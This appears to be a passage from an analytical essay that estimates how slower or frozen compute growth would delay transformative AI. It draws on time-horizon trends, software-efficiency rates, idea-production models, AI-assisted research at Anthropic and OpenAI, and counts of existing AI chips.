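That assumption is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has run at 1.9 times its earlier pace without faster scaling of training compute. With training compute growing at its old pace, the formula could explain that speed-up only if experiment compute had grown about fiftyfold in a year instead of fourfold. METR's main explanation is help from AI, which mostly assists people at Anthropic rather than working alone.

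The finding has several weaknesses. METR itself thinks the true figure could easily be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Naam notes that much of the acceleration visible in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with its rivals. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

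*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's report on bottlenecks (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself). METR saw no evidence that a shortage of training compute, experiment compute, data or new algorithms would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. But METR changed its mind several times during the investigation, and warned that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation. It was also looking at a company whose compute was growing fast. If that growth halved, experiment compute might become a bottleneck quite soon.

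*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and compute for the other 54%. This split gives a rough lower limit on the slowdown. If software progress did not depend on compute at all, halving the growth of compute would make time horizons grow 27% more slowly (half of 54%). Whitfill and colleagues' 50% slowdown is then close to the upper limit, unless returns to compute are diminishing. An ability that is ten years away at the old rate would arrive 3.7 years late at the lower limit and ten years late at the upper one.

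### The trend is no longer seven months

The forecast also depends on the old doubling time, which comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). Kwa and colleagues timed people with relevant expertise on three collections of tasks. They estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes and noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024.

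AI progress has probably accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve fit four measures of AI ability. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher, and their line was roughly two to three times as steep. These three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

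Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months is about half the old one, while compute seems to have kept growing about as fast as before. This is hard to explain with a model in which time horizons grow in proportion to compute. One explanation is that companies had been neglecting reinforcement learning. It took up a small part of their compute at first, so they could expand that part much faster than the total. Once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total does, and time horizons might return to doubling every seven months. Alternatively, AI may now be doing enough of the research to sustain the faster pace. In that case, compute matters less than Whitfill and colleagues assumed, at least as long as there is enough of it to run the AI researchers.

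Individual forecasts were fairly close. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, while the old trend implied slightly less than 20. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, and Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her prediction had been much too conservative. By November, public models had reached 27 hours, only a little above her prediction.

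### From 27 hours to a month

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, uses a working month of about 167 hours in its projections. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6 doublings, or about nine and a half months at 3.6 months per doubling. Halving the rate of doubling would add another nine and a half months, moving the date from about September 2027 to June 2028.

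The table gives the wait for a working month and for a working year of 2,000 hours at three doubling times. Halving the rate of growth would double the wait, so each figure is also the extra delay that halving would cause.

| Doubling time | From 27 hours to a working month | From 27 hours to a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (2019–2025) | 17 months | 40 months |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 11 months | 27 months |
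| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 9.5 months | 22 months |

If software kept its pace and time horizons grew only 27% more slowly than the current trend, month-long tasks would arrive three and a half months late. On the path that OpenAI planned in 2025, compute slows from about 2028, and month-long tasks would not be delayed because they would arrive before then. Year-long tasks would arrive around October 2028 on the current trend, or nine months later if the growth rate of time horizons halved at the start of 2028. The four-year delay in the original forecast has largely disappeared because progress has been faster.

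These comparisons combine results from different tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) emphasises that a time horizon describes a model's ability on one particular set of tasks. The 27 hours comes from newer and harder tasks than the seven-month trend. METR had already replaced part of its original set in January 2026. The doubling time for 2019 to 2025 was again exactly 196 days, which is reassuring, but METR had not retested the models from before 2023. The change in tasks might still explain part of the difference between seven months and 3.6 months.

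A month-long time horizon at 50% reliability would also be less useful than it sounds. METR (2026) cautions that people can't hand over every task shorter than a model's time horizon, because some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Naam estimates that the time horizon for real research inside OpenAI is 16 minutes at 80% reliability. Getting from 16 minutes to a working month takes 9.3 doublings. Even at one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take almost three years, and halving the rate would add almost three more. Naam also finds that time horizons have been growing much more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. If so, both figures are too low.

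So people who think benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do should expect slower compute growth to cause a longer delay, which gives them more reason than AI enthusiasts to think that economic growth matters.

### Erdil's case for a long wait

Erdil (2025), a former Epoch AI researcher, is one of the more careful sceptics. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he gave a median estimate, as of April 2025, of about 20 years until AI could do all the work that people can do remotely, and a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He considered this forecast aggressive by most people's standards, but not by the AI field's.

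He doesn't trust forecasts based on how impressive AI has become, because nobody knows how impressive a system must be to do everyone's remote work. He prefers to extrapolate revenue, especially that of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home. He estimates that the worldwide figure is roughly $20 trillion, allowing for poorer countries having fewer such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.

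But since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had been rising by about $20 billion every quarter. At that pace it would take centuries. Erdil thought this too pessimistic and chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. If the first doubling took one year, seven doublings would take 26 years, compared with seven years at a constant growth rate. He cites internet companies as a precedent. Their combined revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since.

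Erdil also doubts that AI could escape this slowdown by improving its own software. Like Whitfill and colleagues, he thinks research needs compute for experiments. He also thinks many important software ideas work only at large scale, so researchers can't discover them with small experiments. He gave about a 10% chance that within ten years algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. He expects a broader acceleration eventually, once AI has automated much of the economy and far more chips can be built.

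Erdil's remaining argument is about the compute needed to run AI after training. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that AI agents do. Human brains evolved under little pressure to be good at arithmetic, but they had plenty of time to become good at perceiving and acting. Erdil therefore expects AI to have much less of a speed advantage on the last tasks it learns. To do all remote work, it would initially need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do that work now.

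### What has happened since April 2025

Revenue growth has not slowed as Erdil expected. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged in 2026 that the leading AI companies' revenue seemed to be growing faster than before. Capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers, which buy many of Nvidia's chips, rose by $155 billion in 2025 and should rise by about $374 billion in 2026, which is far from a constant increase every quarter. But Erdil claimed that revenue would not keep doubling every year for eight years, and fewer than two of those years have passed. AI shares also fell this autumn, which resembles how his internet precedent ended.

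He also expected no substantial acceleration in algorithmic progress until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right about Anthropic, a substantial acceleration has come before that automation, although a doubling is still far short of the tenfold jump he gave a 10% chance.

His view that research is hard to automate has held up better. OpenAI reports that in October its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% that involved launching one and 25% that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. They succeeded at 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but that was up from 13% in March, so the difficulty may not last long.

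He was also right that agents would be expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, and one in ten used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, and some of that use must be worth far more than it costs. Still, AI researchers at these prices are not a free substitute for human ones, and a company short of compute could run far fewer of them.

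It is too early to judge the 20 years, but Erdil's comparison with brains can show how much they depend on compute growth. He puts a brain at 10^15 operations a second and all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 at 4 × 10^21, about a two-thousandth of the total for eight billion brains. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would match all human brains around the end of 2031. If AI's share of world output had stopped rising at the end of 2025, with the economy growing 3% a year and chips improving as usual, AI compute would reach that level around the end of 2040. If the economy grew 1% a year instead, it would take about eight months longer.

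## How far software could advance without more compute

If better software could do the same work with less compute, AI would not need the computing power of every human brain. If a slump left AI companies with today's chips and researchers and no money for more, the researchers would keep finding better methods, at least for a while. How far software would advance depends on how fast it has been improving and how much of that improvement came from having more compute each year.

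### Why the estimates range so widely

Developers usually change their algorithms, data and compute all at once, so nobody can observe software progress directly. Ho and colleagues isolate it by first estimating what compute does on its own. They gave 179 models a score on one capability scale, and then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family has four models of different sizes that share the same algorithms and data, so differences within a family come from compute. They fitted the equation

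capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the software. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168) every year, which is about 6.

That estimate is very sensitive to k, because the less compute adds to capability, the more of the progress must have come from software. The Llama 2 models have a k of 0.20, which implies a fourfold gain each year, while the Llama 3.1 models have a k of 0.12, which implies a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure less but saw no strong reason to drop it, so their full range for the yearly gain runs from 1-fold to 50-fold. Their central estimate rises to ninefold a year if they follow the models with the best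 software at each date instead of the most capable ones.

The threefold estimate comes from earlier work that measured loss, which reflects how well models predict text. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 showed that this method misses what developers add after pretraining. IT之家 reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index with hardly any change in loss, so this method would find almost no software progress between them.

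Another estimate comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold improvement over 82 records. That is roughly a five- to sevenfold improvement a year. This rate is probably inflated because early contestants could borrow ideas that bigger projects already used.

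| What the estimate holds fixed | Software gain per year |
|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting text | About 3× |
| Capability score, following the most capable models | About 6× (range 1–50×) |
| Capability score, following the best software | About 9× (range 3–40×) |
| Final standard of one small model | About 5–7× |

If the pace of software progress held, a thousandfold gain would take 6.3 years at threefold a year, 3.9 years at sixfold and 1.8 years at fiftyfold. The longest of these times is only about 3.6 times the shortest. At onefold, the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, software would not improve at all. Unless the true rate is close to that, whether the pace would hold without more compute is a much larger uncertainty than the rate itself.

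### Better models without bigger training runs

Capabilities have kept rising recently even where training runs have not grown much. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, the training took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Fourfold growth each year for four years would raise that to 5 × 10^27, about fifty times the 10^26 operations that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below. Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities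 in recent years.

OpenAI had already departed from the trend in 2025, when it used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Transformer gives two reasons. OpenAI was short of chips, since a run large enough to continue the trend would have needed at least 200,000 of its roughly 500,000 chips. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, especially by training models to reason.

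This is good evidence that AI can improve without larger final training runs. It is weaker evidence that AI could keep improving if total compute stopped growing, because the companies' total was still growing quickly. A company that keeps its final runs small can use the rest of its compute for experiments and for serving customers. Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

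### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Progress in pretraining has also sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. From these figures, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Under standard scaling laws, progress would normally slow, because each further multiplication of compute reduces loss by less than the one before.

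The factor of seven is less dramatic than it sounds because the earlier period was unusually slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. The measurement may also be unreliable, because OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces after GPT-4, which can affect the loss, and tested them on a small amount of data. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact, though thezvi doubts this.

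OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and partly to automation. If that is right, the fall in loss is weak evidence of what researchers could do on a fixed budget. OpenAI's explanation also suggests that a slump would take some time to affect new models, because research that companies have already paid for can keep producing results after funding stops growing.

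### How much compute does a new idea need?

Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to measure this directly in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to add up the operations in its experiments and estimate the speed of the hardware.

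Many of the ideas took little compute to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, ran on one machine with eight chips and took about 4 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of 10^26. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Some of those nine still needed many chips for a short time.

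Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on compute. They could have developed about half of them with either the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or eight H100 GPUs. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A slump that only stopped compute from growing would restrict researchers far less than either cap.

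But innovations are taking more compute to develop. Excluding those that needed almost none, the operations used per innovation have grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A company with 500,000 H100s, half of them set aside for research, could still run 250 such projects at once. Hardware needs have grown 2.1-fold a year, and after another five years at that rate, the company could run only about five or six with the same chips.

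Developing these ideas also took more compute than Barnett's figures show, because the figures cover only the published experiments behind ideas that worked. They omit failed experiments and most of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Barnett expects that in a shortage they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

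### Gains that depend on scale

An idea may take little compute to develop but save much only in large models. Suppose a new design saves nothing in a small model, but needs only a tenth of the old design's compute in a model a thousand times larger, and a hundredth in one a million times larger. Someone who tests it only on small models will find no gain. A company that uses the design and moves from the middle size to the largest will record a tenfold improvement in software efficiency without any new invention.

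Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the measured progress depends on scale. The most important case is the transformer, whose advantage over earlier designs grows with scale. Progress in small models was much slower than the usual estimates. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their equation assumes better software helps equally at every scale, and that they did not have enough data to test this in detail.

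I think Barnett and Gundlach could both be right, since Barnett addresses what it takes to discover an idea and Gundlach addresses how useful the idea is afterwards.

The transformer fits both accounts, because eight chips were enough to develop it and enormous training runs made it valuable. A company with frozen compute would keep the gains it already gets at its present scale but lose the further gains from scaling up old ideas. Its software would therefore probably improve more slowly than sixfold a year from the start of the freeze.

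The speedrun counts somewhat against this view, since its contestants made fast progress on a single small model. But they were optimising for that model, and some of their tricks may not help a large one.

### Freezing compute and research effort

The idea-production law can show what a freeze would do. Suppose that transformative AI needs a thousandfold gain in effective compute, which is what the industry achieves in two to three years at the present pace, and that all of it has to come from software. Compute and research effort stay constant. Set today's software efficiency A to 1 and today's growth rate g to ln 6, or about 1.79, which corresponds to sixfold a year. The law becomes

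dA/dt = g × A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by A^(1−β) and integrating from 1 up to A gives

(A^β − 1) / β = g × t

so the wait is

t = (A^β − 1) / (β × g)

If β is zero, ideas get no harder to find and the wait is ln A / g. If β is 0.5, A^β is the square root of 1,000, or 31.6, and the wait is 30.6 / (0.5 × 1.79), or 34 years.

| β | Years to a tenfold gain | Years to a hundredfold gain | Years to a thousandfold gain |
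|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 10 | 34 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 55 | About 560 |

With β at 0.5, software progress has no ceiling, unlike in the case where research effort shrinks, but it slows to about 6% a year by the time software reaches the thousandfold gain. The first tenfold gain takes between one and five years for any β in the table. So people who think transformative AI is close don't need a very precise estimate of β, but for those who think it requires a thousandfold gain, β matters more than almost anything else.

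The starting rate of software progress matters less. With β at 0.5, the wait is 34 years if software starts out improving sixfold a year, 56 years if it starts at threefold, and 16 years if it starts at fiftyfold. If half of measured progress (in logarithms) depended on scaling up compute, freezing compute would cut the sixfold rate to about 2.4-fold and double every wait in the table.

### What is known about β

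The historical data do little to narrow down the wait. Research effort on AI has been growing the whole time, so the data mainly reveal the ratio λ/β, which Whitfill and colleagues estimated at about 0.95 for OpenAI. That history is consistent with a λ of 1 and a β of about 1.05, which imply a wait of roughly 750 years, but also with a λ of 0.5 and a β of about 0.53, which imply about 40 years.

Barnett's data allow a similar calculation. If researchers produced the same number of innovations each year, while the compute behind each one grew 2.5-fold a year and software improved between threefold and sixfold a year, then λ/β was between about 1.2 and 1.9. This estimate is probably too high because the number of researchers and projects was also growing.

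The speedrun gives a more direct estimate of β because its records are successive improvements on the same task. When training time is plotted against the number of records on logarithmic axes, it falls with a slope of about 0.80 at first and about 0.53 later. If every record took the same effort and λ is 1, efficiency is proportional to the number of records raised to the power 1/β. The slopes then imply a β of about 1.25 early on and 1.9 later. At those values, a thousandfold gain would take thousands of years.

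A single fixed task should run out of improvements sooner than a whole field. Speedrun contestants can't change to a different kind of model, as AI companies could with reasoning models when pretraining stalled. The speedrun therefore probably gives a high estimate of β for AI software, while the estimate for computer chips, about 0.2, is probably optimistic. The wait for a thousandfold gain could be anywhere from a decade to many centuries.

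### AI researchers on the same chips

Research effort can grow even when the number of people doesn't. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that by August 2026, more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time. By Anthropic's count, Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development, up from almost none at the start of the year.

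According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI but calls this estimate very uncertain. A one-time speed-up has a limited effect. If AI made research 1.9 times as fast throughout the freeze, the 34 years in the example would fall to 18.

The effect is much larger if AI does all the research, because effort then grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into the law gives

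dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β+λ)

which is the earlier equation with β replaced by β − λ. With both at 0.5, the two cancel, software keeps improving sixfold a year, and the thousandfold gain takes 3.9 years instead of 34. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, progress speeds up as it goes and the wait is 2.8 years.

Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought, has made the best-known case for this software-only acceleration. His argument depends on whether doubling all the research done so far would more than double software efficiency, that is, whether λ/β is above 1. Davidson thinks the historical record makes this plausible, and that AI could therefore improve a great deal before there is time to build many more chips.

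Whether the ratio is above or below 1 matters less for the first thousandfold gain than for later ones, though people often treat 1 as the dividing line between an explosion and a fizzle. With β at 0.5 and Whitfill and colleagues' ratio of 0.95, progress would slow very slightly, and the first thousandfold gain would still take only 4.2 years. The difference between 0.95 and 1.2 becomes large only later, when software may be approaching limits that the equation leaves out.

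Pachocki gives a different reason to expect a jump. When OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model suddenly started solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki thinks a similar jump is plausible in pretraining research, perhaps as soon as 2027, because researchers there have often missed simple ideas for years. He admits pretraining research relies more on experiments than mathematics does.

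### The experiment-compute objection

That reliance on experiments is the main objection to Davidson's argument. A million AI researchers with no spare chips could propose new training methods but couldn't test which ones work. Running the AI researchers would also take compute, leaving less for experiments.

How serious this is depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Suppose that research effort combines the two:

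E = (research labour)^a × (experiment compute)^(1−a)

If experiment compute is frozen and AI labour grows with A, effort grows only as A^a, and β − aλ replaces β. The previous results hold when a is 1, where only labour matters. When a is 0, AI researchers add nothing and the wait is again 34 years.

A survey at OpenAI gives a rough idea of a. OpenAI reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If losing 30% of compute is about as bad as losing 40% of staff, then a is about 0.41. With λ and β both at 0.5, the thousandfold gain then takes about 13 years. Answers to a hypothetical question are a weak basis for a forecast, but they suggest that the researchers consider compute at least as valuable as colleagues.

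Anthropic's experience also suggests a bottleneck. Staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express, but its overall progress only about doubled. Counting only the part of the speed-up that METR credits to AI, each doubling of individual productivity would have sped up progress by about 16%. A shortage of compute for experiments could explain the gap, but staff could also have exaggerated their productivity gains. METR treated their answers as very weak evidence because they came from quick Slack polls. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa infers a smaller gain from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merge per day, which is eight times what it was before AI. He estimates that coding agents alone make each researcher somewhat more than twice as productive.

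Davidson replies that AI researchers could learn more from the same compute by choosing experiments better, running them on smaller models and stopping failures sooner. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Barnett's catalogue supports the first part of this reply, because many important ideas needed only a few chips. Gundlach and colleagues' findings weaken it, because experiments on small models can miss ideas that help only large ones. Using less compute per experiment doesn't help if an experiment is informative only when it uses as much raw compute as the largest training runs.

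METR has tested how good AI agents are at this sort of research on a limited budget. It gave six models up to $10,000 each, which had to cover everything they used, to improve on a recent speedrun record. The best results were real speed-ups of about 1% from GPT-5.5 and 1.5% from Claude Opus 4.8. Human contestants spend about 16 hours on each 1%, mostly on ideas that fail. METR values that time at roughly $2,500, so the same budget would have bought about 4% from people, though the human figure is very uncertain.

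Newer models might do much better, and METR (2026) notes that AI has contributed to other research too, although reports of such work favour the successes. If the compute budget were frozen, the amount of compute AI researchers used would matter as much as their ability. A company that could not buy more chips would have to divert compute to them from experiments or paying customers, and would do so only if they could discover more with that compute than its own staff could.

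## What existing hardware makes possible after growth slows

In a slump, companies would still have the chips they bought during the boom, and better software could make those chips more productive. This overhang is the best reason to expect a short delay. Its size depends on how many chips exist and how many of them researchers could use.

### Counting the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that by the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, of which roughly 16 million were already running. It compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

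Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the total computing power of AI chips rose 2.6-fold in a year. A Russian news report on this finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 12 million H100s by the middle of 2025, so the total a year later was about 31 million.

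Sales figures give nearly the same number. Five large chip companies sold the equivalent of about 4.5 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Adding up the quarters gives 33 million H100 equivalents by mid-2026, and the same pace would bring the total to about 42 million by the end of September and 53 million by the end of December. New chips take around three months to install, so about 40 million are probably running now. This total is rough, because Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips are typically uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way.

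### How much of a thousandfold gain existing chips could supply

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, and perhaps a third of that during training. At that speed, 190,000 H100s could finish the run in 90 days. That is about 0.5% of the 40 million chips now running, which together could finish it in about ten hours.

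Suppose again that transformative AI needs a thousandfold gain in effective compute, this time measured from Grok 4's training run. A year-long run on 1.8 million H100s would supply a factor of 37, so software would have to supply only the remaining factor of 27. No one would need to buy more chips for this run, because the world's two largest AI data centres, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, together hold the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*.

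The table compares how long the gain takes when software must supply all of it with how long it takes when existing chips supply part of it. Both cases assume that research effort stays constant and that software initially improves sixfold a year.

| β | Software supplies all 1,000-fold | Software supplies 27-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 0.25 | 10 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.5 | 34 years | 4.7 years |
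| 1 | About 560 years | 15 years |

The training run would add another year. Even so, when β is 0.5, the overhang shortens the wait from 34 years to less than six. It helps most when ideas quickly get harder to find, because software would then take by far the longest to supply the last factor of 37. But if AI companies have secretly trained models with more compute than Grok 4, existing chips could provide less than a 37-fold increase in compute over today's best models.

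Running a model takes much less hardware than training it. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. If each AI researcher needed 10^15 operations a second, Erdil's estimate for a human brain, the chips now running could support about 40 million AI researchers. That would be an enormous research staff, but only 0.5% of the world's population. A slump that froze the stock of chips might therefore do more to slow transformative AI's spread through the economy than to prevent its development, though that spread is part of what makes AI transformative.

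Better software would also ease that limit. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level. If efficiency improved 9-fold a year for two years, the same chips could support more than three billion AI workers. But some of the fall in cost came from newer chips, and that part would stop if nobody bought them.

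The H100 count also understates how well the newest chips run AI agents, because agents depend heavily on memory and on connections between chips. Li estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while peak computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each Nvidia GB300 chip should do the work of eight older H200s, but in a test with the model Kimi K3 it produced only about half the predicted output.

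### Most of the chips already have work

A company can't easily take 1.8 million H100s away from other uses for a year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million in total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It used roughly half of that year's compute to serve around a billion users. Its computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, so it may now have close to seven million H100s' worth. The year-long run would take about a quarter of that, or half of its research compute if it still uses the same share to serve users.

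The five leading AI developers used computing power equal to about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of 16 million running in total. Other companies used the rest for cloud services, recommending posts and advertisements, and running smaller models. AI developers could in principle rent some of those chips, but few are likely to be idle, because demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*).

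A slump could free some chips by reducing demand for AI services, but this would also reduce AI companies' revenue. It might leave no company able to afford a training run on those chips, although a government could pay for one instead.

### When the chips wear out

If companies stopped buying AI chips, most of their computing power would last for a few years and then disappear quickly, because most of the chips are new. Epoch AI notes that AI hardware generally lasts for several years but that the exact figure is controversial. If every chip lasts five years and companies stop buying at the end of 2026, they will have bought the equivalent of 53 million H100s, most of it during 2025 and 2026. About 46 million would still be working at the end of 2029, 33 million at the end of 2030, and none at the end of 2031. If chips last only three years, none would be working by the end of 2029.

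Keeping the stock of chips at its present size is much easier than making it grow. If chips last five years, companies would have to buy the equivalent of about 10.6 million H100s a year, a third of what they are on course to buy in 2026. If chips last only three years, that share rises to slightly more than half. Spending could fall even further than purchases of computing power, because each dollar buys more computing power every year. The overhang would probably survive a severe slump as long as a few companies kept replacing their chips.

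The overhang can grow only if someone keeps buying chips, and the largest buyers already depend partly on outside funding. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now invest more than their operations bring in, which Google had never done before in its 22 years as a public company. If lenders withdrew, these companies could still buy many chips, but the stock would grow more slowly and little of it would sit idle.

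### What a tenfold cut would do

A 2026 analysis used a mathematical model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, to compare two ways a company could get from one AI milestone to a later one. In one case, the company's compute and staff stop growing at the first milestone. In the other, its compute falls to a tenth of its level at that point and stays there. Progress in the second case is about six times slower (80% range 3.5 to 8), so a milestone that would take two years to reach with frozen compute would take about twelve after the cut.

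The cut applies equally to experiments, AI agents that do research, and final training runs. Let Q be the effective compute that has gone into the company's best model so far. If the company spends C operations a year on training, and its software efficiency is A, then Q rises by C × A a year. Its percentage growth rate is therefore

growth rate of Q = C × A / Q

Immediately after the cut, C is ten times smaller, so Q grows a tenth as fast. Software (A) slows by less, because it also depends on people and because the company can drop its least useful experiments. Let k be the factor by which research effort falls, after allowing for diminishing returns. If k is 4, software improves a quarter as fast at first. A then grows faster than Q, so C × A / Q rises, and progress partly recovers until A and Q are growing at the same rate.

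To find where it settles, compare the company after the cut with its uncut counterpart when both have the same Q. The company with less compute got there later and had more time to improve its software, which is now r times as efficient. Its training adds r/10 times as much to Q each year, so if N is the overall slowdown,

N = 10 / r

Software progress is also N times slower. Research effort is k times smaller, and the extra software has used up more of the easy ideas, which makes further progress harder by a factor of r^β:

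N = k × r^β

Replacing r with 10/N gives N = k × (10/N)^β. Multiplying both sides by N^β and taking the root gives

N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

With k at 4 and β at 1, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. The company's software is then 1.6 times as efficient as its counterpart's at the same level of capability. If ideas never got harder to find (β = 0), the slowdown would be only fourfold. If β were extremely large, better software could hardly compensate for the lost compute, and the slowdown would approach tenfold.

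The same formula works for smaller cuts if the size of the cut replaces the 10. In the table, β stays at 1, and research effort is assumed to always respond to compute as it does in the worked example.

| Compute left after the cut | Fall in research effort | Slowdown compared with frozen compute |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| 50% | 1.5× | 1.7× |
| 20% | 2.6× | 3.6× |
| 10% | 4× | 6.3× |

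An economic slump would usually fall near the top of this table, because existing chips keep working even if companies buy fewer new ones. A government could cause a much larger cut. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring AI companies to use 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Because some safety research also helps capabilities, the equivalent of about 10% would be left for improving AI. For a company that now uses half its compute for research and training, this would be a fivefold cut, and progress would be about 3.6 times slower than with frozen compute.

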